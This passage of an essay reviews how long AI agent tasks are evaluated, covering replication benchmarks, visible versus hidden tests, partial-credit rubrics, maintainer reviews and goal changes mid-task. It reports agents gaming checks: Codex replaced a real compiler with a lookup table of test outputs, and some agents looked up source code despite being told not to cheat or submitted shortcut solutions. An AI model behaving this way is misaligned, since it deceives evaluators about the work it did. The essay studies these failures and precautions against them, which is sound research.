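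Making agents write in another language can limit how much remembered code helps them. MirrorCode's leaderboard usually has agents write each program in both Go and Ada, a language with much less public code to learn from. A model that remembered gotree's Go code couldn't just reproduce it in Ada. Comparing the two scores still can't settle whether a model memorized the program, since models are probably better at Go in general and might translate remembered code into Ada. According to the MirrorCode paper, as Clark quotes it, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400. They couldn't have done this only by copying the Go code.

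Yang and colleagues tried something similar by forbidding agents to use the original program's language. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest. If remembered text were the main source of success, scores should have fallen for more models. But the rule also changed which languages agents picked, raising Python's share from 36% to 51% of runs. The GPT models may have improved because the rule pushed them towards a language they use well.

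The structure of the agents' programs is further evidence against direct copying. In ProgramBench, agents chose the original's language only half the time, and their better solutions had far fewer files and functions. Vetto adds that a model that has seen some code can't necessarily recall it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't answer a question that starts from B.

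So word-for-word recall is unlikely to explain most of the results. Recall of a program's general design, file formats or odd special cases is much harder to rule out. A fairer test would use programs written after the model's training data ends. Epoch AI expects the abilities it measured to carry over to unfamiliar code, which seems plausible, though this evidence doesn't show how well they would.

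### Reading the newer scores

The 56%, 44% and 32% figures come from the MirrorCode paper. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a different configuration, so its scores shouldn't be compared with the paper's.

| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages | All six for small and medium programs | Two per program, usually Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
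| Time per attempt | No limit | 7 days |

The difference could be large. If Opus 4.7 had solved all ten small programs every time and each program counted equally, its 56% overall score would imply about 27% on the other 15. The larger token budget might raise that figure, but the seven-day limit could lower it and would have ended the 19-day run less than halfway through.

The leaderboard is also expensive to run. It gives each model three attempts at each of 30 tasks, or 90 in all. At the price of the April attempts on pkl, a model that used all 10 billion tokens every time would cost about $500,000 to test, though most attempts should need far less.

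The models in the paper are no longer the strongest. A related benchmark, Vals AI's *Code Migration*, gives some idea of what newer ones can do as of October 2026. It has models reimplement working programs in another language. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest accuracy, 69.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 67.7%. These scores are too close to show much about which model is best. Sonnet 5.5 averaged 352 million tokens, 3 hours 20 minutes and about $76 per task, so the old $10 limit would have been far too low here as well.

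### What a fixed specification leaves out

Clark sees MirrorCode as evidence that agents can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves by experimenting with it. That seems right for systems like those in MirrorCode, which respond immediately and consistently and can be run thousands of times without harm, but an agent can't experiment so freely on a company's live payment system.

An agent also can't learn what a user wants the way it learns what an existing program does. Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what the software should do, but a manager may be undecided, give a vague answer or want something different next week. When people ask for new software, there is usually no finished version to copy.

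Matching output doesn't show whether the code is good, either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass every ProgramBench test while running far more slowly or using far more memory than the original. The program can also be a single enormous file that would be hard to maintain.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests some of what replication misses. Experienced open-source maintainers developed its method, which grades a solution on whether it is good enough to merge. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says that in its experience models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes.

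The new version also separated models that had scored similarly. Six models that scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria for correctness and design. Because both changed at once, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from judging design and how much from harder tasks.

Exact matching can reward behaviour that a user wouldn't want. If a test triggers a bug in gotree, the agent has to reproduce the bug to pass. An agent that fixed the bug would fail that test and therefore the whole task.

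## How the result of a long task is checked

Unlike the tasks in MirrorCode and ProgramBench, most long tasks have no original program to compare the result with, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a good result and how to check for it.

Reading the whole result becomes impractical as tasks get longer. When METR (2026) had people review bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, the human-written ones changed about 17 lines on average. A reviewer can read that in minutes, but not the 16,000 lines of gotree. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate research papers and found that grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours.

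Evaluators therefore leave most of the grading to programs or other language models, but these also struggle with long tasks. A large project can be partly right in many ways. For example, most of its parts may work, or all of them may work separately but not together. An agent that runs for hours also has more time to find a way to pass the checks without doing the work. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 15% of the tasks in five major benchmarks of command-line agents have graders that an agent can cheat.

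### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's score on tests it can see overstates the quality of its work. It used 30 programming tasks, whose reference versions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser of the JSON data format to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that it can run as it works. The visible tests check one feature at a time. Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, check whether the features work together. For example, if the agent is building an SQL database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might use all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

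Zhao and colleagues then subtract one pass rate from the other:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

A program that passes every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode about 2,000 times in total. Each agent worked inside a search program that had it write and improve successive versions of its solution. The agents generally passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for weaker models, and longer searches did not reliably shrink it.

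The best-known result is that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points per doubling. This figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes bad runs rather than typical ones. The detailed results put the increase at about 27 points. The worst-case gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size predicts the gap only loosely, explaining about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

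One of the largest gaps between visible and hidden test results came from a task to write a compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only recognised each test program and looked up its output in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

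Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected versions with higher visible scores, so it kept the table instead of the real compiler.

### What a gap can show

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but their case studies suggest that the name is too broad. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. Because of this, one SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A programmer who tested only one feature at a time could make the same mistake without trying to cheat.

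They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The tests used during its development contained only valid programs, so nothing had prompted Claude to handle invalid ones.

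A gap of zero can be misleading too. Some programs in the compiler task had no gap because they did not work at all and failed both sets of tests.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, lists several innocent reasons for a gap. The hidden cases may be harder or deliberately different, the scoring may differ, or the results may be noisy. To allow for these, its researchers compare the agents' gap with that of a fixed reference design. On a task about multistorey concrete buildings, the agents' gap was larger by 0.107 points of reward (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

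The same correction would change nothing in SpecBench, because its reference programs pass every test and so have no gap. This shows that the hidden tests can be passed, but they could still be harder than the visible ones.

Large gaps between an agent's scores on data it has seen and data it has not seem to be a useful warning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Most runs did at least slightly worse on the unseen data, but the typical gap was much larger in runs that a model judged to be reward hacking. That model had access to the scores on the unseen data, so its judgments do not independently confirm the link between large gaps and reward hacking. A large gap is probably best treated as a reason to read the code.

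Many hidden failures occur because the agent tests its work poorly. OWE-Bench examined seven tasks where scores during development were a poor guide to the final result. In five of them, the main failure was that the agent had not tested its work on cases like the hidden ones. Desai and colleagues found signs of weak checking in 524 of the 526 failures they analysed.

Showing the agent more tests does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. The SQL result is also less impressive because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points. These results make it a little less certain that visible tests explain most of the difference between MirrorCode and ProgramBench.

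### Making cheating harder

An agent can't pass hidden tests with a lookup table, but it may find other ways to cheat. As a precaution, MirrorCode and PaperBench grade the work somewhere the agent has never had access to. In PaperBench, the evaluator copies the agent's code to a new machine and runs it from the beginning, which makes it easier to tell whether the code produces the results or the agent just saved the expected numbers in a file.

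Another precaution is to cut off the agent's internet access. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench and told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges read each trajectory, and a majority had to agree before a task counted as cheating. They flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. In 79 to 95% of the flagged runs, the agent had looked up the original source code.

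For the three models with high rates, the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on detecting cheating afterwards, so they blocked internet access in the main benchmark.

Reviewing trajectories is also difficult when the agent has made an honest mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether models could find the first mistake in failed attempts of 20 to 200 steps, where people had already located the mistakes. Current models could not do this reliably, but the researchers found that training could make them better at it.

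SWE-Marathon has 20 software tasks, each estimated to take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Most come with visible tests for the agent to use while working and stricter hidden tests for the final score. Desai and colleagues kept some tests visible because the instructions might otherwise have to spell out details that engineers normally discover by testing.

The check depends on the kind of work. A C compiler's results are compared with GCC's on 896 tests. Code that has to run fast is checked for correctness before it is timed. For a copy of the chat program Slack, another agent also tries out the interface. The copy's final score is the lower of the two results, so a chat program that handles messages perfectly still fails if its interface doesn't work.

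Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues make sure that a human-written solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. They also have a "cheating" agent look for shortcuts. During the attempts, other software checks for forbidden methods and, on six tasks, blocks internet access.

Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold made 1,300 attempts in total, and no combination solved more than 30% of the tasks. A model-assisted review of every trajectory for cheating then found what looked like an attempted shortcut in 13.8% of attempts. In 10.2%, or 132 attempts, the agent submitted work that contained a clear shortcut, and none of these received credit. The rates differed greatly between models, with GPT-5.5 submitting a shortcut in 26% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

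The perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review could detect cheating only if it left signs in the trajectory or set off one of the checks. Desai and colleagues would have counted an attempt with undetected cheating as an honest success, and they acknowledge that the true rates of cheating may be higher.

### Partial credit

PaperBench uses a rubric for each of its 20 papers to show how close an agent came to finishing. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of that paper's authors.

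A rubric is a tree. At the top is the goal of replicating the paper, which branches into its main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements. The smallest ones, 8,316 across all the papers, are simply pass or fail. Every requirement above them gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ reflects how important a requirement is, not how hard it is to meet.

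Each of the smallest requirements covers one of three things: whether the agent wrote the right code, whether that code ran, or whether its results match the paper's. Code that looked right often did not lead to the right results. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, scored 43.4% on a version of the benchmark that graded only the code, but 24.4% on the full one.

Starace and colleagues used a model to grade the attempts, which cost about $66 per attempt. The model's grades matched those of human experts on 83% of the individual requirements. Grading errors would not cancel out if they all went in the same direction, as with errors in METR's human times.

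Even when every step is graded correctly, the total score can be misleading. Suppose a shop wants a new invoicing program, and the evaluator divides the job into ten steps. One step is to load the shop's existing invoices, which the shop needs before it can switch to the new program. Agent A completes every step except that one. Agent B loads the invoices and completes five other steps, but leaves out four reports that the shop needs only once a year. A scores nine out of ten and B scores six, but the shop can use only B's program.

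| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All steps count equally | 90% | 60% |
| Loading invoices counts six times as much | 60% | 73% |
| Zero unless the invoices load, then equal steps | 0% | 60% |
| Zero unless every step is complete | 0% | 0% |

If loading the invoices has weight $w$ and every other step has weight 1, A scores $9/(9+w)$ and B scores $(5+w)/(9+w)$. B scores higher only if $w$ is greater than 4. A larger weight lowers A's score further but never to zero, even though A has delivered nothing the shop can use. For an essential requirement, a rule that sets the whole score to zero if the requirement isn't met, like the one in FrontierCode 2.0, makes more sense than a heavy weight.

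An agent can also complete the new work but break something that worked before. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two sets of tests for each of its 20 programming tasks. The first set covers the new requirements, and its tests fail on the starting code and pass on a human-written solution. The second covers existing behaviour, and its tests pass on both. Each set gives a step score for partial progress, but the agent passes the task only if it gets 100% on both.

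Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for the highest pass rate, had these results over three attempts at each task:

| | New requirements | Existing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Average step score | 50.7% | 99.1% |
| Attempts with a perfect score | 20.0% | 78.3% |

Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on both sets in 16.7% of attempts. Despite the 99.1% figure, it broke something in more than a fifth of all attempts. The percentages imply that in 60 attempts it met every new requirement 12 times and damaged existing behaviour in two of those 12.

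The score for existing behaviour is hard to interpret alone, because an agent that changed nothing would get 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest share of attempts with no damage, 88.3%, but averaged only 25.3% on the new requirements. Feng and colleagues think it probably broke less because it managed to change less.

The step scores also distinguish early failures from near misses. Opus 4.6 scored below 30% on the new requirements in 38.3% of its attempts. In another 11.7%, it scored between 80% and 100% but did not complete them.

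### Whether anyone could use the work

Reviewers may still reject work that passes every test. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a review of whether the work was ready to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the project's own tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready for the project to accept.

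Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The project's maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks, so the agent's work could still have saved them time.

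This was a small study of a model that is now old, and METR's staff reviewed the work instead of the maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards. METR addressed some of these problems in its larger March 2026 study. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, from five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

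The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Some of their rejections were therefore a matter of taste or chance. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% approval rate would have an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the bug. Maintainer scores seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the best model at each point in time.

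Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI says that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. METR had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 bugs, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one bug. In this sample at least, the tests were much more likely to pass bad work than to fail good work.

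METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had only one try, whereas a human developer would usually revise the patch after comments from the maintainers. Feedback raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on LongCLI-Bench from 16.7% to 55% when Feng and colleagues let it try again with the test results from its previous attempts.

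## When the user changes the goal during the task

The checks in the previous section work because the evaluator knows from the start what the agent should produce. If the user changes the goal during the task, the right result changes too, and some of the agent's finished work may become useless or harmful. The agent should then abandon the original goal, which would normally count as goal drift.

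### What adapting involves

In the earlier trip example, the agent had bought a €600 flight when the user cut the total budget from €1,500 to €1,000. To adapt, it has to do several things, and an evaluator could test each of them separately:

| What the agent has to do | In the trip example | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | Read the message about the budget | Does its next plan use €1,000? |
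| Work out which instructions still hold | Keep the arrival time and walking distance, drop the old limit | Do later searches use all the current conditions? |
| Keep useful work | Reuse the list of nearby hotels | Does it repeat searches it has already made? |
| Undo what is now wrong | Exchange the flight if no suitable hotel costs €400 or less | Does the airline's database contain only one ticket? |
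| Replan | Find a cheaper flight and hotel together | Does the new combination fit the budget? |
| Finish | Book the hotel and report the total | Do the bookings exist, and is the total right? |

An evaluator who checks only the final bookings would give a zero both to an agent that missed the message and to one that cancelled the flight but ran out of tokens before buying another, although these failures need quite different fixes. A pass can also be misleading, because an agent that cancels everything and starts again may end up under €1,000 even after paying a fee it could have avoided.

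In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of this kind in an agent using a map website. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent still based its final answer on a route from the old starting point. In the successful run, it changed the "From" field and recalculated the route before answering.

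Coding agents can fail in less visible ways. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed programming tasks while agents were working on them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, when a collaborator added a feature. The agent used the new feature at first, then removed it. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work detected the removal. In another case, the agent reversed an action that the user had cancelled, but failed the checks on its code.

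### Measuring recovery time

Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) built *AgentChangeBench* to measure adaptation in more detail. It has 315 customer-service tasks: 50 for banks, 100 for airlines and 165 for retailers. A language model plays the customer, using one of five personalities, such as an impatient business traveller or a nervous beginner. Each task has an ordered list of goals, for example proving one's identity, reviewing transactions and then disputing a charge. The simulated customer moves from one goal to the next during the conversation, and the agent never sees the list.

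The success score gives partial credit for three things:

$$\text{Success} = 0.25C + 0.45A + 0.30B$$

$C$ is the share of required information that the agent gives the customer, $A$ is the share of required actions it carries out, and $B$ is the share of behavioural rules it follows. Tool efficiency is $0.6T + 0.4P$, where $T$ is the share of tool calls that run successfully and $P$ is the share with inputs in the correct form. A call counts as redundant if it exactly repeats another within three turns, or if the agent makes more than two calls to the same tool in a batch.

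Recovery time has three parts, each measured in turns from the customer's change of goal. The first ends when the agent acknowledges the new goal, the second when it first uses a relevant tool, and the third when it achieves the new goal. If the agent never does one of these, that part is infinite.

Suppose a bank customer asks to see recent transactions. The agent looks up the customer on turn 2 and retrieves the transactions on turn 4. On turn 5, the customer realises that a bank card is missing and asks the agent to lock it. The agent retrieves the same transactions again on turn 6, and says on turn 7 that it will lock the card. On turn 8 it enters the wrong card number and gets an error, and on turn 9 it locks the right card. By then it has completed every required action, but has given only one of two required pieces of information and followed only one of two rules about its behaviour.

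| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 72.5% |
| Tool efficiency | 0.6 × 4/5 + 0.4 × 5/5 | 88% |
| Redundant calls | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Time to acknowledge | 7 − 5 | 2 turns |
| Time to first relevant tool call | 8 − 5 | 3 turns |
| Time to achieve the goal | 9 − 5 | 4 turns |

The wrong card number lowers $T$ but not $P$, because it has the correct format. The three recovery times are more informative than the success score here because they show that the agent lost two turns before responding to the request and another to a mistake.

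The benchmark's recovery rate is less useful. It counts a change as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. An agent that promised to lock the card and then did nothing would count as recovered.

The results below are for banking and for newly written airline and retail tasks. All three models are now old.

| Tasks | Model | Success | Changes recovered | Redundant calls |
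|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 59.5% | 92.2% | 13.5% |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9% | 79.2% | 24.1% |
| Banking | GPT-4o | 51.3% | 79.3% | 61.5% |
| Banking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 58.5% | 71.8% |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 50.7% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3% | 53.5% | 66.5% |

In airline and banking tasks, GPT-4o recovered from more changes, but Claude had higher success scores. In retail, GPT-4o and Gemini had almost the same success score, although their recovery rates differed by more than 34 percentage points. Acknowledging a new goal is evidently a poor predictor of achieving it. The success scores are also generous because they include partial credit. Under the stricter pass^k, GPT-4o and Gemini often scored zero on the new airline and retail tasks.

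The redundancy figures may be too high. About a third of GPT-4o's redundant retail calls broke the limit on calls to the same tool, and some of those could be legitimate, such as looking up three different orders. The 48.6% recovery rate that Rana and colleagues highlight for Gemini on the new airline tasks is best ignored, because their detailed results don't include that measurement and they say they lacked the credits to make it.

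A larger problem is that the benchmark can't measure how much harm the goal changes did. Banking customers might have received equally poor service if they had stated all their goals at the start.

### The control an experiment needs

To measure the effect of a mid-task change, an evaluator needs to know how well the agent would have done if it had known the final requirements from the start. In the trip example, suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with a fixed budget of €1,500, 60% with a fixed budget of €1,000, and 50% when the budget falls from €1,500 to €1,000 partway through. The change itself lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 50%. Comparing 50% with 80% would overstate the effect, because the other 20 points come from the smaller budget, which makes the task harder no matter when the agent learns of it.

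Evaluators should therefore compare agents that receive the final requirements from the start with agents that end up with the same requirements after a correction. Both groups should have the same tools, limits and final checks. The evaluator also has to make sure that the task is still possible after the correction. If the €600 flight can't be exchanged and every suitable hotel costs more than €400, the agent can no longer succeed, however well it adapts.

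AGIBenchmark provides this control with two versions of each task. C0 gives the agent the final information from the start, while C1 gives it old information and corrects it later. The tasks cover travel, personal affairs, general enquiries, customer service, finance, office documents, software and data analysis. Zhu and colleagues checked that a solution based on the old information fails every task, so an agent can't pass by ignoring the correction.

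One task is to order office chairs from the cheapest suitable supplier. In C1, the number of chairs rises from 36 to 44 when the agent first looks at the quotes, which makes a different supplier cheapest. The goal score is zero if the agent orders 36 chairs, or if it orders 44 from the supplier that was cheapest for 36.

The benchmark has four measures. $G$ is whether the agent achieved the goal, $P$ is whether it obeyed the rules, and $E$ is whether its report had enough evidence. $J$ is 1 only if the agent passed every measure that applied. A model that does almost nothing can have a perfect $P$ because it breaks no rules. $P$ and $E$ added little to $G$. In the 930 attempts where all the measures applied, agents achieved the goal 276 times, and 265 of those attempts also passed $P$ and $E$.

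Zhu and colleagues used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The corrections lowered the overall success rate from 36% to 27%:

| Model | Goals achieved with final information from the start | Goals achieved with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 17 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
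| All 15 models | 129 of 360 | 97 of 360 |

The effect varied by task. Three tasks, including the chair order, accounted for 19 of the 52 changes from success to failure and none of the 20 changes from failure to success. Ten models ordered the chairs correctly in C0, and seven of them failed in C1. On the three software tasks, by contrast, seven attempts changed from failure to success and only one from success to failure.

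Most corrections arrived when the agent first looked at the affected information, before it had acted on it. These tasks mainly test whether an agent notices a correction and uses the new information. They provide little evidence of whether it can undo finished work. The software tasks test this more directly, because the correction arrived after the agent had started to edit the code. Yet those were the tasks where agents did better with a correction than without one. With only 45 pairs of attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

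An agent also has to know what it has already done before it can decide what to undo. AGIBenchmark tested this separately on 12 tasks by giving an unclear reply the first time the agent tried an important action, such as booking a train. Agents achieved the goal in 67 of 180 attempts when the action had worked and in 14 of 180 when it hadn't. In 235 of the 310 attempts where the unclear reply appeared, the agent didn't succeed in either checking the result or repeating the action. If the user then lowers the budget, such an agent could plan around a ticket it doesn't have.

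### Departures from the plan

AGIBenchmark planned to run each model on one registered device. One operator instead ran five models on rented graphics cards in two machines with different driver software, and three of those models ended up split between the machines.

This departure provided some evidence of how much results vary between runs, because eleven attempts ran twice with the same random seed. The three pairs that stayed on the same rented card matched exactly, but all eight that ran under different drivers differed. In five of those eight, either the score changed or the correction reached the agent in only one of the two runs. The C0 and C1 attempts also had different seeds, so many individual changes between success and failure could be noise. But noise alone should cause about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so the split of 52 to 20 suggests that the corrections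 did some harm.

Zhu and colleagues also report that one computer went to sleep during an attempt and that another attempt paused for an unknown reason, though neither attempt exceeded its time limit. They had planned for two people to write a second scoring program, but instead used Claude Code, which had helped write the first. The two programs agreed on every goal result, but both could be based on the same misunderstanding of a task.

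In 31 of the 360 C1 attempts, the agent never reached the point where it would have received the correction. Zhu and colleagues rightly kept these attempts in the results, because removing them would have meant comparing a selected group of C1 attempts with all of the C0 attempts.

Two other benchmarks of coding agents use similar controls. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares giving all the requirements at once with giving them in stages, with or without problem reports from the user. *SpecPath* (2026) also keeps the workspace and existing code the same, so that only the history of the specification differs.

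### How much the timing matters

A late change should be harder to handle, because more of the agent's work depends on the old goal. The clearest evidence comes from models reasoning about a single problem rather than working as agents. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave models altered mathematics and programming problems, interrupted their reasoning partway through, and inserted a correction that restored the original problem. Each model's normal accuracy on the original problem served as a matched control.

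In one problem, groups of students take 45-minute turns in an escape room. The altered version has 12 students from each of four grades and room for 6 at a time, which makes 8 groups and 360 minutes. The correction changes this to 10 students per grade and room for 8 at a time, which makes 5 groups and 225 minutes. A model that ignores the correction gives the wrong answer, but one that accepts it can reuse its method with the new numbers.

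Wu and colleagues made the corrections after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the model's usual reasoning. Accuracy generally fell as the correction came later, by up to 60%. At the 30% point, about four-fifths of the errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model's reasoning treats the correction as possibly wrong and continues with the old problem.

Adding a short statement that the correction came from the user eliminated the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder mathematics and programming, though Qwen3 still had trouble with programming. With the statement, GPT-OSS-20B did equally well on programming problems regardless of when the correction came, and used at most 110% of its usual reasoning. A late correction therefore doesn't have to hurt performance or require much more reasoning, at least when the model has no actions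 to undo.

SWE-Shift tests how the timing of a goal change affects coding agents that have already modified files. Huang and colleagues saved the agent's state at nine points in each of 120 scenarios and continued from each saved state twice, once with the change and once without. Their main measure, paired success, requires the agent to succeed in both continuations, although an agent also gets credit if it finishes before the change was due.

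| System | Paired success with late changes compared with early ones |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.1 points lower |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15.4 points lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.5 points lower |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.9 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.6 points higher |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.2 points higher |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.0 points higher |

"Early" means the first three points and "late" the last three. The stronger systems clearly did worse when the change came late. The three systems that did better with late changes averaged only 5 to 8% paired success overall, so their scores had little room to fall, and their small gains may be noise. The nine points come from a reference solution rather than each agent's own progress, so an agent that works quickly could be almost finished at a point that counts as early.

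In SWE-Shift, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4% of continuations without a goal change and 24.8% of those with one. This is a much larger drop than in AGIBenchmark, but the two drops are measured against different kinds of control. Both SWE-Shift continuations start from the same state, so differences in the earlier work can't explain the drop. But the continuation with a change may add requirements, such as preserving a collaborator's code, while the other keeps the original ones. Part of the drop could therefore come from a harder task, as with the smaller travel budget. A third group that knew the final requirements from the start would help separate the effect of the change from the effect of added difficulty.

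Most of the 12 kinds of change in SWE-Shift aren't changes of goal. Seven affect the code, tools or surroundings, and two involve outdated or misdirected information. The other three are feedback, a revised goal and newly revealed requirements. For newly revealed requirements, 13 of the 17 systems had no paired successes, while Fable 5.1 reached 16.2% and Astra 14.9%.

### Interrupting web agents

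Zou and colleagues interrupted agents on 165 web tasks, by default 60% of the way through the steps an agent had taken on the initial request. The new message added a detail, corrected a mistake or withdrew a requirement. Their measure of recovery is the share of tasks that the agent completes within $k$ actions of the interruption:

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}[\tau_i \leq k]$$

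Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent needed after the interruption to complete task $i$. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if $\tau_i$ is at most $k$ and 0 otherwise. Unlike the recovery rate in AgentChangeBench, this measure gives no credit for acknowledging the new message.

When the user's message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Agents that recovered usually did so quickly, and extra actions helped little. When Opus never received the added detail, it met the final request in only 22 of the 165 tasks (13%).

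That comparison shows that Opus used the new information, but not how much the interruption hurt its performance. An agent that doesn't know the final request will usually fail, so almost any ability to use the message looks like an improvement. The comparison lacks Opus's success rate with the complete request from the start, which is needed to measure the interruption's effect.

The same problem affects the results for repeated interruptions. Opus succeeded on 5% of tasks with no interruptions and 42% with three, but each message contained information it needed. DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped improving after the second message, scoring 21.2% with two and 20.6% with three. The messages also didn't invalidate the agent's earlier progress, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether an agent can undo its work.

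### Whether the changes are realistic

Real users may not announce a change of goal as clearly as simulated ones do. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers follow planned sequences and often state the new goal outright. A real customer might hint at a new goal, pursue two at once or return to an earlier one.

Simulated users can also fail to follow the plan. In a sample conversation from AgentChangeBench, the customer was supposed to ask the agent to unlock a card and later move on to disputing a charge. Instead, the customer asked for both in the first message, so the goal didn't change as planned. Near the end, the customer asked about wire transfer limits, which weren't on the list of goals. An evaluator who relied on the list would misjudge when the goal changed and what it changed to.

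AGIBenchmark avoids this by attaching the same notice to a tool's reply for every model. This makes the experiment easier to repeat, but less like a conversation with a person. Neither method is clearly better. Fixed notices suit comparisons between models, while a customer service benchmark probably needs users who are sometimes vague.

Some changes make the task easier. If the user no longer cares how far the hotel is from the venue, the agent has more hotels to choose from and its current plan may already be good enough. In the web tasks, agents that never learned of a withdrawn requirement often met the final request anyway. Averaging these cases with corrections, where ignoring the message almost always led to failure, would make agents look better at adapting than they are.

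Using the same final requirements removes most of this problem, but a correction may still help by drawing attention to a rule. An agent given all the information at the start might overlook one line in a long document, while a notice about that line is hard to miss. This could explain some of the improvements in AGIBenchmark. An evaluator could test this by sending the control group a notice at the same moment, repeating the rule without changing it.

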